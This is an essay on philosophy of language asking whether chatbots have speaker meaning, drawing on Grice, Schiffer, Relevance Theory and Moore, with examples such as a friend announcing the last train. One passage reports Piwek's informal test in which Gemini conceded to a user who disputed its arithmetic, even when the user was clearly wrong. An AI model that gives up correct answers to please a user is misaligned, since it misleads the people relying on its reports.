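# Can a Machine Mean What It Says? Speaker Meaning, Intention and Apparent Intent in Machine Speech

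## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine means what it says?

Speaker meaning is what someone means by an utterance on a particular occasion. Philosophers of language distinguish it from sentence meaning, which is what a sentence means in a language, whoever utters it. Until recently, almost everything that produced fluent sentences was a person, so it rarely mattered whether a fluent sentence came from a speaker who meant something by it. It matters now because language models also produce fluent sentences, which are often true and which people act on. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a chatbot is trained further to converse as an assistant. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether the machine means anything by its sentences, and some of the disagreement comes from treating questions that can have different answers as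 a single question.

In everyday English, "Do you mean what you say?" is usually a question about sincerity. A liar who tells you that the last train leaves at ten, knowing that it left at nine, is insincere but still means something by the words, or the lie would not work. The dispute about machines starts with the more basic question of whether they mean anything at all.

### The last train

Suppose a friend says "The last train leaves at ten" over dinner at half past nine, glancing at the clock. A station loudspeaker plays the same sentence from a recording. A parrot that has spent years in the ticket office squawks it. A chatbot displays it after a user asks about getting home.

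The first question is whether the words mean something. Any English speaker can say what the sentence means without knowing much about who produced it. The parrot is the only doubtful case. Its noise sounds like an English sentence, but one might doubt that a parrot utters English at all, much as one might doubt that scratches left on a rock by the weather could spell "TEN".

Whether the producer means something by the words is a separate question. The friend does, but the parrot, on the usual view, does not, since it only reproduces a sound. The loudspeaker does not either, although an announcer recorded the words and railway staff set the recording to play. The British philosopher Paul Grice, whose work is the starting point for much of the later debate, discussed the similar case of traffic lights in *Meaning* (1957). He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic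 was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city corporation, meant this by the change. He still thought that the lights involved "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". Even that reference is hard to trace with the chatbot, because no engineer wrote the sentence about the train or knew that it would appear.

The remaining question is whether anyone performs a speech act, an act done in saying something, such as asserting or promising. The friend asserts that the train leaves at ten, and you can blame her if it left at nine. A passenger who trusts the loudspeaker and misses the train can complain to the railway, even if no employee had that evening in mind when the announcer made the recording. Nobody has grounds for complaint against the parrot. It is an open question whether the chatbot's sentence is an assertion and, if so, whose.

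The answers can differ even when everyone involved is human. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes a station employee who reads out the departures because the job requires it and does not care whether any passenger believes them. The announcement still seems to communicate something. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a doctor whose instructions, as worded, differ from what the doctor had in mind. A nurse who follows them as worded is right about what the words mean, and it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the meaning was an illusion.

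### Natural and non-natural meaning

The verb "mean" also has a use that involves no speaker. Smoke means fire, but nobody means anything by smoke. Grice called this natural meaning and contrasted it with the non-natural meaning of words, signals and many gestures. Only non-natural meaning leaves room for error. Grice's test was whether one can say that something meant X and then deny X without contradiction. "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" contradicts itself. Three rings of the bell on a bus in Grice's day meant that the bus was full, but one could add without contradiction that it was not full because the conductor had made a mistake.

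His other tests draw the same distinction. We can infer from the three rings that the conductor meant, or at least should have meant, that the bus was full. The spots support no such inference. We can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but it would be odd to say that the spots mean "he has measles".

The friend's sentence has non-natural meaning, and keeps it even if the railway changed the timetable that morning. The parrot's squawk may have natural meaning. It probably means that somebody has often said those words near the bird, and a traveller who knows where the parrot lives could sensibly hurry after hearing it. A chatbot's output can also have natural meaning, since a reply that gives last year's departure time may mean that its training text was out of date. So a sentence can be good evidence about trains even if nobody has told the traveller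 anything. How reliable a chatbot is and whether it means something are therefore separate questions, and the dispute about machine speakers concerns non-natural meaning.

### Sentence meaning, speaker meaning and implicature

Within non-natural meaning, what a sentence means can differ from what a speaker means by it. The sentence meaning of "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about whether the hearer is able to do something, but a speaker at dinner ordinarily means it as a request for the salt, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

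Grice later used the term "implicature" for what speakers convey without saying it. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of someone who asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that he is doing quite well and "hasn't been to prison yet". The remark about prison states only that he has not been there, but it suggests something more, perhaps that he is the sort of person to give in to temptation. Hearers can work out implicatures because they expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, an expectation that Grice called the Cooperative Principle. When a remark seems to fall short of it, the hearer looks for something further that the speaker could be trying to convey.

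At the dinner table, the sentence meaning of "The last train leaves at ten" leaves open which line, which day, and whether ten is in the morning or the evening. You fill these in from the situation. Nobody had asked about trains, so if your friend is being cooperative, the fact must bear on the evening somehow. It would if she had to catch that train, so you gather that she wants to leave. She can take this back without contradicting herself by adding "but I'm staying with my sister tonight". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) treats this as a mark of implicature. Similarly, someone who tells a driver low on petrol that there is a station round the corner suggests that it is open, but can cancel the suggestion by adding that they do not know whether it is. Speakers cannot cancel what follows logically from their words without contradicting themselves.

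If a user asks a chatbot whether there is time for dessert and it replies that the last train leaves at ten, the user will take this as a "no" (or as a "yes", if it is only eight o'clock), by the same reasoning they would use with a friend. That reasoning assumes that the other party is cooperating and has something to convey. So the fact that readers draw the conclusion easily doesn't show that the machine is cooperating or has anything to convey.

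### Intention and aboutness

The words "intention" and "intentionality" cause a good deal of trouble in this literature. An intention is a plan or purpose to do something. In philosophy, intentionality, or aboutness, is the property of being about something or directed at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of a mind aimed at its objects as a bow aims an arrow, and warns against confusing it with intention in the ordinary sense. Beliefs, hopes, fears and intentions all have aboutness, but intentions play a special part in bringing about actions.

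Your friend believes that the last train leaves at ten, and she intends to catch it. Her belief and her intention are both about the train, but the intention gets her out of her chair. Aboutness does not require an existing object, since a passenger can wait for a train that the railway has cancelled. This is part of what has puzzled philosophers since Franz Brentano brought the topic into modern philosophy in 1874. A printed timetable, which has no intentions, is also about trains in some sense.

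For a chatbot, this raises two questions. The first is whether its words, or the states inside the network that produce them, are about trains. The second is whether anything in the system amounts to an intention, and in particular a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect a hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. As with the timetable, the words could be about trains without the system intending anything. A philosopher who denies that language models have "intentionality" could be denying either aboutness or intention.

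### How a chatbot produces a sentence

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains the basic process plainly. When a user types a question, the program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to the same philosophers' earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector is generic, so "leaves" gets the same numbers whether the text is about trees or trains. The vectors then pass through many layers of the network. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts them with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "the train leaves", the numbers for "leaves" come to reflect the word "train"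 before it.

From the result the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The last train leaves at", the token "ten" may get a high probability and "giraffe" almost none. A separate rule then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable or by drawing at random in a way that favours the probable ones. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and any single sample from it. The same model might produce "ten" on one run and "22:00" on another.

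The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes text, often trillions of words of it, and at each point assigns probabilities to what comes next. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After many adjustments, the network becomes good at continuing almost any text, but this "base model" is not yet a chatbot. It might continue a question about trains with another question about trains, as a phrasebook would.

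A second stage, posttraining, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations and then on human judgements. In the standard method for this last step, people rank replies, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings with a numerical score. They then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Lin objects to the common picture of posttraining as a detachable filter over a neutral core, because posttraining changes the same weights that hold what the model learned before. The finished product usually includes other parts besides the model. If it can look up timetables, the program adds tonight's timetable to the model's input tokens, and "ten" then depends on that text as well as on the weights.

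*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, distinguishes the network from the character it simulates. According to the paper, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, since predicting a story or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. Posttraining then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the user talks with something like a character in a story, and the network is more like the story's author. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to speak of the character's beliefs and goals, as we do with fictional people, but grant that it may be fraught to speak of the network's. They are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether the network has any agency apart from the character. Lin, by contrast, holds that these systems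 have no unified beliefs or intentions. "Does the chatbot mean it?" may therefore be about the network, the Assistant character or the whole product with its timetable lookup, and the answer may differ for each.

### The redescription fallacy

The argument that a system cannot mean anything because it only predicts the next token follows a pattern that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. People reason that because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and it therefore lacks some more sophisticated capacity. According to Millière and Buckner, this reasoning overlooks posttraining, which optimises the model for something other than predicting the next token of a corpus. It also treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

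The second mistake is deeper, because it would remain even if posttraining did not exist. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* compares the inference to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because its activity consists of neurons firing. Both descriptions are true, but neither settles what the parts can do when suitably organised. For the inference to hold, a critic would have to show that a system fitting the simple description cannot have the capacity in question.

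*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) answers the first mistake with an argument about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, the makers added colours and moulds to suit, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the formula has stayed largely the same, so on this view it is still a water displacer. The difference is whether the makers reworked the product for its new use. Developers do rework language models to answer questions and give advice, so the models are like Play-Doh in this respect. Token prediction also cannot explain why one model might answer questions about baseball well while another gives good baking advice, since both predict tokens.

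The same philosophers distinguish this slogan from another, that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together without grasping what they mean. Parrots mimic sounds and do not predict words, and something that predicts words might in principle also use them meaningfully. Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether language models do. This limits how far their argument helps here, because a thing can have the function of answering questions about trains without meaning anything by the answers, and a printed timetable is nearly such a thing.

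The fallacy does not make training irrelevant. Millière and Buckner accept that a model's data and learning objective plausibly limit what it can come to represent, and that mathematical results show particular network designs cannot solve some problems. They object to explaining a model by its objective alone when researchers can also examine the trained system, through controlled experiments on its behaviour and interventions on its inner workings. Which of those findings are relevant depends on what meaning requires. Someone who thinks words can take their meaning from the people who used them before may hardly need to look inside the network to decide whether "The last train leaves at ten" is about a train, while someone who thinks a speaker must intend something will want to know whether anything in the network does.

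## What must a speaker intend in order to mean something?

Before looking for an intention behind a chatbot's words, we need to know which intention speaker meaning requires. Grice reached his answer by proposing simple definitions of speaker meaning and looking for counterexamples. Most later accounts either build on his answer or attack it.

Grice began with a theory that leaves intentions out. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had suggested, roughly, that a sign means something if it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience and that attitude tends to make speakers produce the sign, both as a result of conditioning in the use of the sign to communicate. Grice replied that people going to a dance tend to put on a tail coat, and anyone who sees them do so tends to conclude that they are going to a dance. Both wearers and observers have learned the connection, but putting on a tail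 coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance". Requiring the conditioning to come from communication excludes the coat, but then the theory explains meaning by something that already involves it. The theory also doesn't account for what one speaker means by a sign on one occasion. Chatbots' replies tend to produce beliefs, and training has conditioned chatbots to give such replies, but if Grice is right, that is not enough to make a chatbot a speaker.

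### Building the definition

According to Grice, a speaker who means something must intend the audience to believe it and to recognise that intention. To show that the first intention isn't enough, he imagines leaving another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe the other man did it. He intends to produce a belief, but we wouldn't say that he meant anything by leaving the handkerchief, because his plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise his intention.

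Grice argued that to mean something, a speaker must do more than openly intend to produce a belief. The speaker must also intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the belief. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, intending her to believe that John is dead and no doubt intending her to see that he intends this. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. In Grice's view, Herod and the child let somebody know something, which is different from telling them. To explain the difference, he considered how one might inform Mr X that another man is too familiar with Mrs X. One could show him a photograph of the pair, or draw them and show him the drawing. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises an intention to inform him. The drawing will persuade him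 only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, since it could otherwise be a doodle. Grice concluded that one can mean something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

The recognition must also work as a reason. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that the grunter wants him to blush. Recognition causes the blush, but the man has no control over it, and Grice did not think that the grunt meant anything. The definition for statements then runs as follows. A speaker S means that p by an utterance x if and only if, for some audience A, S utters x intending:

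1. that A believe that p (the belief clause);
2. that A recognise that S intends this (the recognition clause);
3. that this recognition be at least part of A's reason for believing that p (the reason clause).

An utterance in this sense can be a gesture or a flash of the headlights. For requests, Grice took the intended effect to be an action. He could get a miserly visitor to leave by throwing a pound note out of the window, but he would not mean anything by it. The visitor would go after the money without needing to recognise Grice's purpose. If Grice pointed to the door instead, he would mean that the visitor should go.

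When your friend tells you "The last train leaves at ten," she intends you to believe that it does. She also intends you to recognize that intention, which is why she tells you instead of just leaving a timetable open where you might see it. And she expects you to believe her partly because you can see she is trying to inform you, and she would be unlikely to do that if she didn't think it was true. If you thought she was quoting a film, her words would give you no reason to believe it. All three clauses hold, so she means that the last train leaves at ten. She may also hope that you will offer her a lift to the station. On Grice's account, that hope is not part of what she means if she is relying only on your having the information. If she had instead shown you the railway's timetable on her phone, the case would be closer to the photograph.

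Each clause concerns what the speaker intends. If a door slams while your friend is speaking and you miss her remark, she has failed to communicate, but she still meant something. By the same reasoning, a chatbot cannot satisfy any of the clauses just because a user is convinced that it is telling them something.

### Hidden intentions

Critics soon devised cases in which someone satisfies all three clauses without telling anyone anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. An employee is playing bridge against his boss. He wants the boss to win and to know that he wants this, but an outright signal about his cards would be too crude. So when he gets a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile of pleasure. He intends the boss to notice the difference and reason that the employee has faked a smile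 in the hope that it would pass as genuine and give his hand away. The boss should then conclude that the hand really is good, since the employee would not bluff his own boss at bridge.

The employee intends the boss to believe that the employee has a good hand, to recognise this intention, and to believe it for that reason. Yet the employee has carefully avoided telling him so. He conceals only that he wanted the boss to see through the smile.

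Strawson's *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964) had already described a case with this structure, and Stephen Neale's *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language* (1992) gives a version with rats. Your friend is about to buy a house that you think is infested, and you let rats loose in it while he watches. You know he is watching, but he doesn't know that you know. Because he sees you release the rats, he will not take them as evidence of an infestation, but he will conclude that you want him to believe in one and that you would not want this unless it were true. Strawson proposed a fourth clause, that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention in the recognition clause. This excludes both the rats and the smile, but Strawson warned that even four clauses might not be enough.

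The philosopher Stephen Schiffer showed in 1972 that the warning was justified. In one of his cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts it, Alice is singing at the piano when Bob comes in. She wants him to leave, so she sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice. She intends him to see that she wants him gone and to leave partly for that reason, but she also intends him to think she is relying only on the noise to drive him out. One could exclude this case by requiring her to intend Bob to recognise what she is really relying on. But in a second case, an accomplice has tipped Bob off. Alice now does intend him to recognise what she is relying on, but she intends him to think she does not intend this. For each clause added to the definition, one can construct a new case with the deception one level further up, so the definition may never end.

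Schiffer's remedy was to require mutual knowledge. Two people have mutual knowledge of something if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. For example, two people facing each other across a table have mutual knowledge of the candle between them. Schiffer required a speaker to intend to make it mutual knowledge that the speaker is trying to affect the hearer through the hearer's recognition of that attempt. The employee does not intend this, because he wants the boss to stay ignorant of part of his plan.

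Grice worried that mutual knowledge replaced an endless list of intentions with an endless list of things to know. Schiffer called the regress harmless because ordinary knowledge generates one too, since someone who knows that Berlin is in Germany also knows that they know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better answer, which is that both people need only learn of the candle in a way that also shows them that they have both learned of it. Each can then work out as many further levels as they need, which in practice is very few. This seems to answer the objection that finite minds cannot have mutual knowledge.

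Grice considered two other ways of stopping the regress. One was to say that it stops by itself, because at some point the deceptive intentions become too complicated for anyone to have. But Grice and Schiffer both saw that nobody can say where that point lies. This solution would also make the nature of communication depend on how much complexity humans happen to be able to handle, and a machine might handle more or less.

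Grice's preferred solution was to require that the speaker not intend to deceive the hearer about the intentions listed in the definition. He saw that this might look ad hoc, and Kent Bach and Robert Harnish asked why a definition of meaning should exclude elaborate deceptions but allow lies. A reasonable answer is that speakers need only be open about their attempt to get the hearer to believe something. Someone who lies about the last train hides what they believe about the train, but not that they are making this attempt. Schiffer's complaint that the requirement may fail to exclude some of his more intricate cases is harder to answer.

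*Saying, meaning, and implicating* traces the regress to a mistake made after Grice's original 1957 paper. In that paper, Grice wrote of producing an effect "by means of the recognition of this intention", so that a single intention refers to itself. He, Strawson and Schiffer later broke it up into a series of intentions, each directed at the one before, and another can always be added. A speaker with a single self-referring intention wants the hearer to recognise all of it, which the employee at the bridge table does not. On this proposal, to communicate successfully is to have the intention recognised. A hearer can recognise it without believing what the speaker says, so the proposal needs a different account of the intended effect.

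### Speakers who are not trying to convince anyone

There are independent reasons to doubt that speakers must intend to produce a belief. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815 means just that, but doesn't intend to make the examiner believe it, since the examiner already does. Grice replied that the student intends the examiner to believe that the student believes it. This is plausible for exams, but Grice extended the idea to statements in general, where it is less attractive. Neale reports the worry that talk would then be mainly about speakers' own states of mind, whereas your friend at dinner was telling you about a train.

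Reminders raise a similar difficulty. Rachel has forgotten an acquaintance's name, and Roger murmurs "Rose". Rachel already believes that the woman's name is Rose, so Grice suggested that a speaker may intend the hearer to have an activated belief, one that is before the hearer's mind and not merely stored. That seems right, but the effect that suits the exam does not suit every reminder. Neale describes a host who has lost track of the time during a philosophical conversation. The other person, who earlier doubted aloud that the dinner guest would come at all, says that the guest will arrive in half an hour. The speaker makes the remark to get the host thinking about the guest, whatever the speaker believes. So the definition needs either a list of alternative effects or a weaker effect that covers them all.

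Reminders also count against the reason clause. The name "Rose" prompts Rachel's memory whatever she thinks Roger intends. Neale adds the example of someone who says, in a squeaky voice, "I can speak in a squeaky voice". The voice proves the claim, much as the photograph did, but the speaker surely means it. Grice kept the clause regardless, partly because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he valued conversation as a free activity in which people respond to reasons. Schiffer dropped it, and so does Neale. Neale's definition requires only that the speaker intend the audience actively to entertain the thought that p, intend the audience to recognise this intention, and not intend to deceive the audience about either intention. Without the reason clause, Herod may count as meaning that John is dead. Neale doesn't mind, and the drawback does seem small, since few people have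 firm views about what Herod meant and hardly anyone will deny that the squeaky speaker meant something.

A diary has no audience except perhaps its author. Griceans reply that the diarist writes for a future or possible reader, just as someone practising a speech in an empty room can have possible listeners in mind. This is reasonable for most diaries, because people keep them to read later, but less convincing for someone who writes a page intending to burn it that evening. One could say that this person writes as if for a reader, but that replaces a real intention to affect somebody with an imagined effect on an imagined audience.

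The station employee who reads out the departures without caring whether anyone believes them is the hardest case. Schiffer's general reply to such examples is that they involve meaning only in an extended sense that depends on the ordinary cases. On this view, the announcement means that the London train departs at four because that is what people usually mean by those words. The philosopher William Alston doubted that such cases are mere extensions, and also that treating them that way is good method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as open. Schiffer's reply also proves too much, because if an announcement can get its meaning from what other people usually mean by the words, so can a recording or a chatbot's output. This does not show that the employee, the recording or the chatbot means anything.

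A better reply is that a speaker must intend to be understood, rather than believed. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* takes this view, following the philosopher John Searle, among others. If you say "I'm sorry I broke your vase", you have communicated an apology as long as the owner understands it, even if they doubt that you are sorry. An employee who speaks clearly into the microphone presumably intends the passengers to understand, whether or not they believe the announcement. If an employee is too bored to care even about being understood, perhaps we should accept that this person reads out a meaningful sentence and means nothing by it.

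### Does the speaker come before the sentence?

Grice also thought that what people mean by a sign on particular occasions explains what the sign means in general. "The last train leaves at ten" means what it does because of what English speakers do, or should, mean when they use it. Speaker meaning does not depend on sentence meaning in the same way, because people can mean things by signs with no established meaning. In an example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who is asked how she feels answers by silently taking some aspirin out of her bag.

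A speaker's intention can settle what she means, even though listeners normally work out her meaning from the sentence she utters. The sentence also limits what she can intend. As Neale points out, speakers cannot intend an effect that they think they have little or no hope of producing. Someone who wants to convey that Paris is beautiful in springtime will therefore not normally choose a sentence about the economic importance of beet farmers, although in a strange enough context that sentence could convey this.

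Mark Platts raised a more serious objection. A language contains infinitely many sentences, and nobody has ever uttered most of them. If sentences get their meaning from what people mean by them, most sentences mean nothing, which is absurd. A Gricean could reply that an unuttered sentence means what speakers would mean if they uttered it. But the obvious explanation of why they would mean that and not something else is that the sentence already has a meaning, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

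The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes starting from words as more promising. On this account, people regularly use a finite stock of sentences, and their intentions fix what those sentences mean. This in turn fixes the meanings of the words in them, which can then combine into new sentences. Nobody has yet explained in detail how intentions could fix the meaning of a word. Grice's later, 1968 version relied on linguistic rules that speakers somehow follow without being aware of them, and he admitted that this was a mystery. It also relied on propositions (roughly, what sentences say), which already involve a notion of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the common view that his mature theory reduces all meaning to intentions. These problems don't rule out the more modest claim that sentence meaning depends on lasting patterns in what speakers mean.

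Chatbots constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. If the reply to Platts works, those sentences can have meaning because people have long used the words in them to mean things. A Gricean could accept this and still deny that the chatbot means anything by them. A further question is whether words keep their meaning when no speaker is using them to mean something.

### What a chatbot would need

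The definition can apply to the network, the Assistant character or the whole product. Suppose we apply it to the Assistant, which has just told a user that the last train leaves at ten.

To satisfy the belief clause, the Assistant would have to aim to get the user to believe this or, on the weaker versions, to consider or understand it. The tail coat example shows that a tendency to produce such beliefs is not enough. If Neale is right that speakers cannot intend an effect they think impossible, the Assistant also could not think the effect impossible. Whether training can produce real aims, or only something that looks like them, is a separate dispute.

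To satisfy the recognition clause, the Assistant would have to intend the user to realise that it was trying to inform them. This seems to require the Assistant to represent the user, in some way, as having thoughts about what the Assistant is trying to do. Less demanding accounts deny that even human speakers need anything this complex.

To satisfy the reason clause, the Assistant would have to intend this realisation to be part of the user's reason for believing the reply. Many users instead trust a chatbot as they trust a thermometer, because it is usually right, and that is closer to natural meaning. A reply that simply displays the railway's own timetable resembles the photograph. But the clause concerns what the speaker intends, so how users treat the machine does not settle whether the Assistant satisfies it. Schiffer's and Neale's versions drop this requirement.

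A machine with no intentions would satisfy Grice's ban on hidden intentions, since it would have none to hide. Mutual knowledge is a more demanding condition, and how demanding depends on the formulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schiffer requires the speaker and hearer to actually share this knowledge. A chatbot with all the right intentions would then mean nothing when it addressed a user who was convinced that chatbots have no intentions. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the speaker only has to intend to bring about the mutual knowledge. That is more plausible, because your friend would still mean something by her remark even if you doubted that other people have minds.

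The computer scientist Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, applies Grice's definition to conversational models. He points out that the definition takes the notions of belief, intention and recognition for granted, although philosophers and psychologists have questioned whether they are sound even for people. He cites the claim by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that most of the reasons people give for what they do are rationalisations after the fact. He also thinks it "somewhat too convenient" to dismiss conversational models on the ground that they have no intentions. Developers' fine-tuning arguably gives a model implicit goals, such as following instructions and avoiding inappropriate replies, and a prompt may add others. This is a fair warning against a quick dismissal, but it does little to show that the models meet Grice's definition,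 because a system can have the goal of following instructions without intending anyone to recognise anything.

Piwek notes in Grice's defence that Grice did not want to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Grice thought that explicit plans to mean something were rare. We usually presume that speakers intend what their words normally convey. In doubtful cases we look at the context, so we don't think a man who calls for a pump at a fire wants a bicycle pump. Sometimes we ask the speaker afterwards. A chatbot can do well by these standards, since it generally uses words in the usual way, gives relevant replies and will explain what it meant if a user asks. But Grice offered these standards as ways to tell which intention a person has, and we already assume that a person who speaks has one.

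Piwek turns instead to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who sees the basic use of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that it is raining may not then say that it isn't, and must answer anyone who asks how they know. In July 2024 Piwek tested two chatbots at this game by asking them to multiply two large numbers and challenging their answers. Google's Gemini always conceded that the user was right, even when the user was clearly wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, offered to recompute the result after every challenge. Piwek found both responses appropriate for a machine but unlike those of a speaker who cares about their contribution to the conversation. However, a careful human bookkeeper might well offer to check the result again too. The trials were also informal, and developers have long since replaced the models.

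Piwek concludes that speaking is a social activity in which people care how others assess what they say and assess others in turn, whereas a language generator produces strings to a specification. He uses the term "chatbot conceit" for building a generator and presenting its output as dialogue so that it appears to speak, and he challenges researchers to find what would turn generation into speaking. A Gricean would answer that the generator lacks intentions towards the reader. Piwek's condition, caring about how others judge one's words, is not part of Grice's definition, and it might exclude the bored station employee as well as the chatbot.

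## Does meaning something require thinking about other minds?

A fourteen-month-old says "Train!", pulls at her father's sleeve and looks up at him until he turns round. Most people would say she means something. By Grice's definition, she does so only if she intends her father to believe there is a train and to recognise that she intends this. She must therefore think about what he thinks she is trying to do. Many philosophers think this asks too much of her, and of most adults too. If they are right, a chatbot could mean something without having such thoughts.

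### What children understand, and when

The objection about adults is that talking seems too automatic to involve the intentions Grice describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone telling you that coffee is ready. On Grice's account, she must intend you to believe it and also intend you to believe that she intends to inform you. Few people notice such intentions in themselves when they say that coffee is ready. Grice often heard this objection at his lectures, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan prominently stated it in 1984.

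In a standard experiment behind the complaint about children, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Children start to pass such tests between three and a half and four, which suggests that they don't understand until then that other people can have false beliefs. Yet they communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday. Deaf children with hearing parents learn words for mental states late, and are also late to reason about what others think. They improve once they learn the words, even on tasks that need little language. And some autistic people acquire language although, on the standard view, autism impairs the ability to attribute mental states to others.

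Other psychologists report that infants are sensitive to other people's mental states before they can talk, and Michael Tomasello argues that communication before language must already be Gricean. The encyclopedia describes the matter as hotly debated. The toy test also requires more than Grice did. A toddler could see that her father hasn't noticed the train, and want him to notice it, without understanding that he might hold a false belief about a box. But to meet Grice's conditions she would still have to want him to recognise what she wants, and the evidence that one-year-olds want this is much weaker than the evidence that they communicate.

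Grice replied that he was giving a rational explanation of communication, not describing what goes on in speakers' heads. According to *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control*, others quickly turned his analysis into a psychological theory. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez have defended Grice's reply using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and the method it uses. Two calculators might both double a number, one by multiplying it by two and the other by adding it to itself. On this defence, Grice describes the task. Geurts and Rubio-Fernandez add that people may attribute thoughts to one another unconsciously, so not noticing ourselves do it is weak evidence that we don't.

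This answer works well for the person announcing coffee. It helps less with the toddler, because if she cannot think about her father's thoughts by any method, leaving the method open makes no difference. Defenders of Grice may also not welcome what the answer implies about machines. If his account leaves the method open, nobody can use it to exclude a chatbot merely because the chatbot works by predicting tokens. Anyone who wanted to exclude the chatbot would have to argue that nothing in the system, at any level of description, amounts to the required intentions.

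### Mutual manifestness

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who founded Relevance Theory, an approach to communication, kept Grice's emphasis on intentions. But they thought that mutual knowledge, Schiffer's remedy for hidden intentions, demanded too much of finite minds, so they replaced it with a weaker notion, mutual manifestness. An assumption is manifest to someone at a given time if they can represent it mentally and accept it as true, whether or not they actually do. For example, it is manifest to people on a railway platform that the station clock is smaller than the station, even if none of them has ever thought about it. An assumption is mutually manifest to two people, roughly, if it is manifest to both of them and that fact is also manifest to both.

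Sperber and Wilson define a communicator as someone who produces a stimulus that makes it mutually manifest that she intends to use it to make a set of assumptions manifest or more manifest to her audience. The set can be vague, as when someone wants to convey an impression. They also drop Grice's reason clause, so showing a photograph and telling someone a fact become two ends of a continuum. *Relevance theory and the social realities of communication* quotes a passage in which they say that in all such cases the communicator requests attention and thereby suggests that the utterance is worth attending to.

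The toddler requests attention, and her tugging makes it obvious to both of them that she wants her father to notice something. Sperber and Wilson's account does not require a long chain of thoughts about thoughts, but it still requires some thoughts about minds. She must intend her wish to be obvious to both of them, and Sperber and Wilson regard understanding an utterance as attributing mental states. If one-year-olds have no thoughts about minds at all, she fails this definition as well.

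The ticket-office parrot fails because it does not intend to make anything about trains manifest. It may well be manifest to a chatbot's user that the Assistant is trying to tell them when the last train leaves, but manifest assumptions can be false, so this could happen even if the Assistant intended nothing. The account still requires the machine to have a real intention and to be the sort of thing to which assumptions can be manifest. The second requirement depends on whether the machine's inner states count as mental representations.

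### A goal and somebody to address

Richard Moore has tried to keep what is right in Grice's account while removing most of its psychological demands. He drops the requirement that the speaker intend the reason clause. A hearer may respond partly because she sees that someone is addressing her, but the speaker need not intend this to be her reason. *The origin of great ape gestural forms* applies Moore's approach to apes. On this approach, a communicator produces an utterance with a goal and openly addresses it to an audience, for example by making eye contact, and the audience tries to infer the goal. The paper uses "communicative intention" and "goal" interchangeably, and argues that great apes can do all of this.

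On Moore's account, the toddler clearly means something. She wants her father to look at the train, gets his attention, and keeps going until he looks. The parrot is a less simple case than it was for Grice. Suppose it has learned that squawking "The last train leaves at ten" brings the clerk over with a nut, and it turns to face the clerk when it is hungry. It could then mean something by the squawk, though something closer to "feed me" than to anything about trains. A parrot that only repeats a sound it has heard would still mean nothing.

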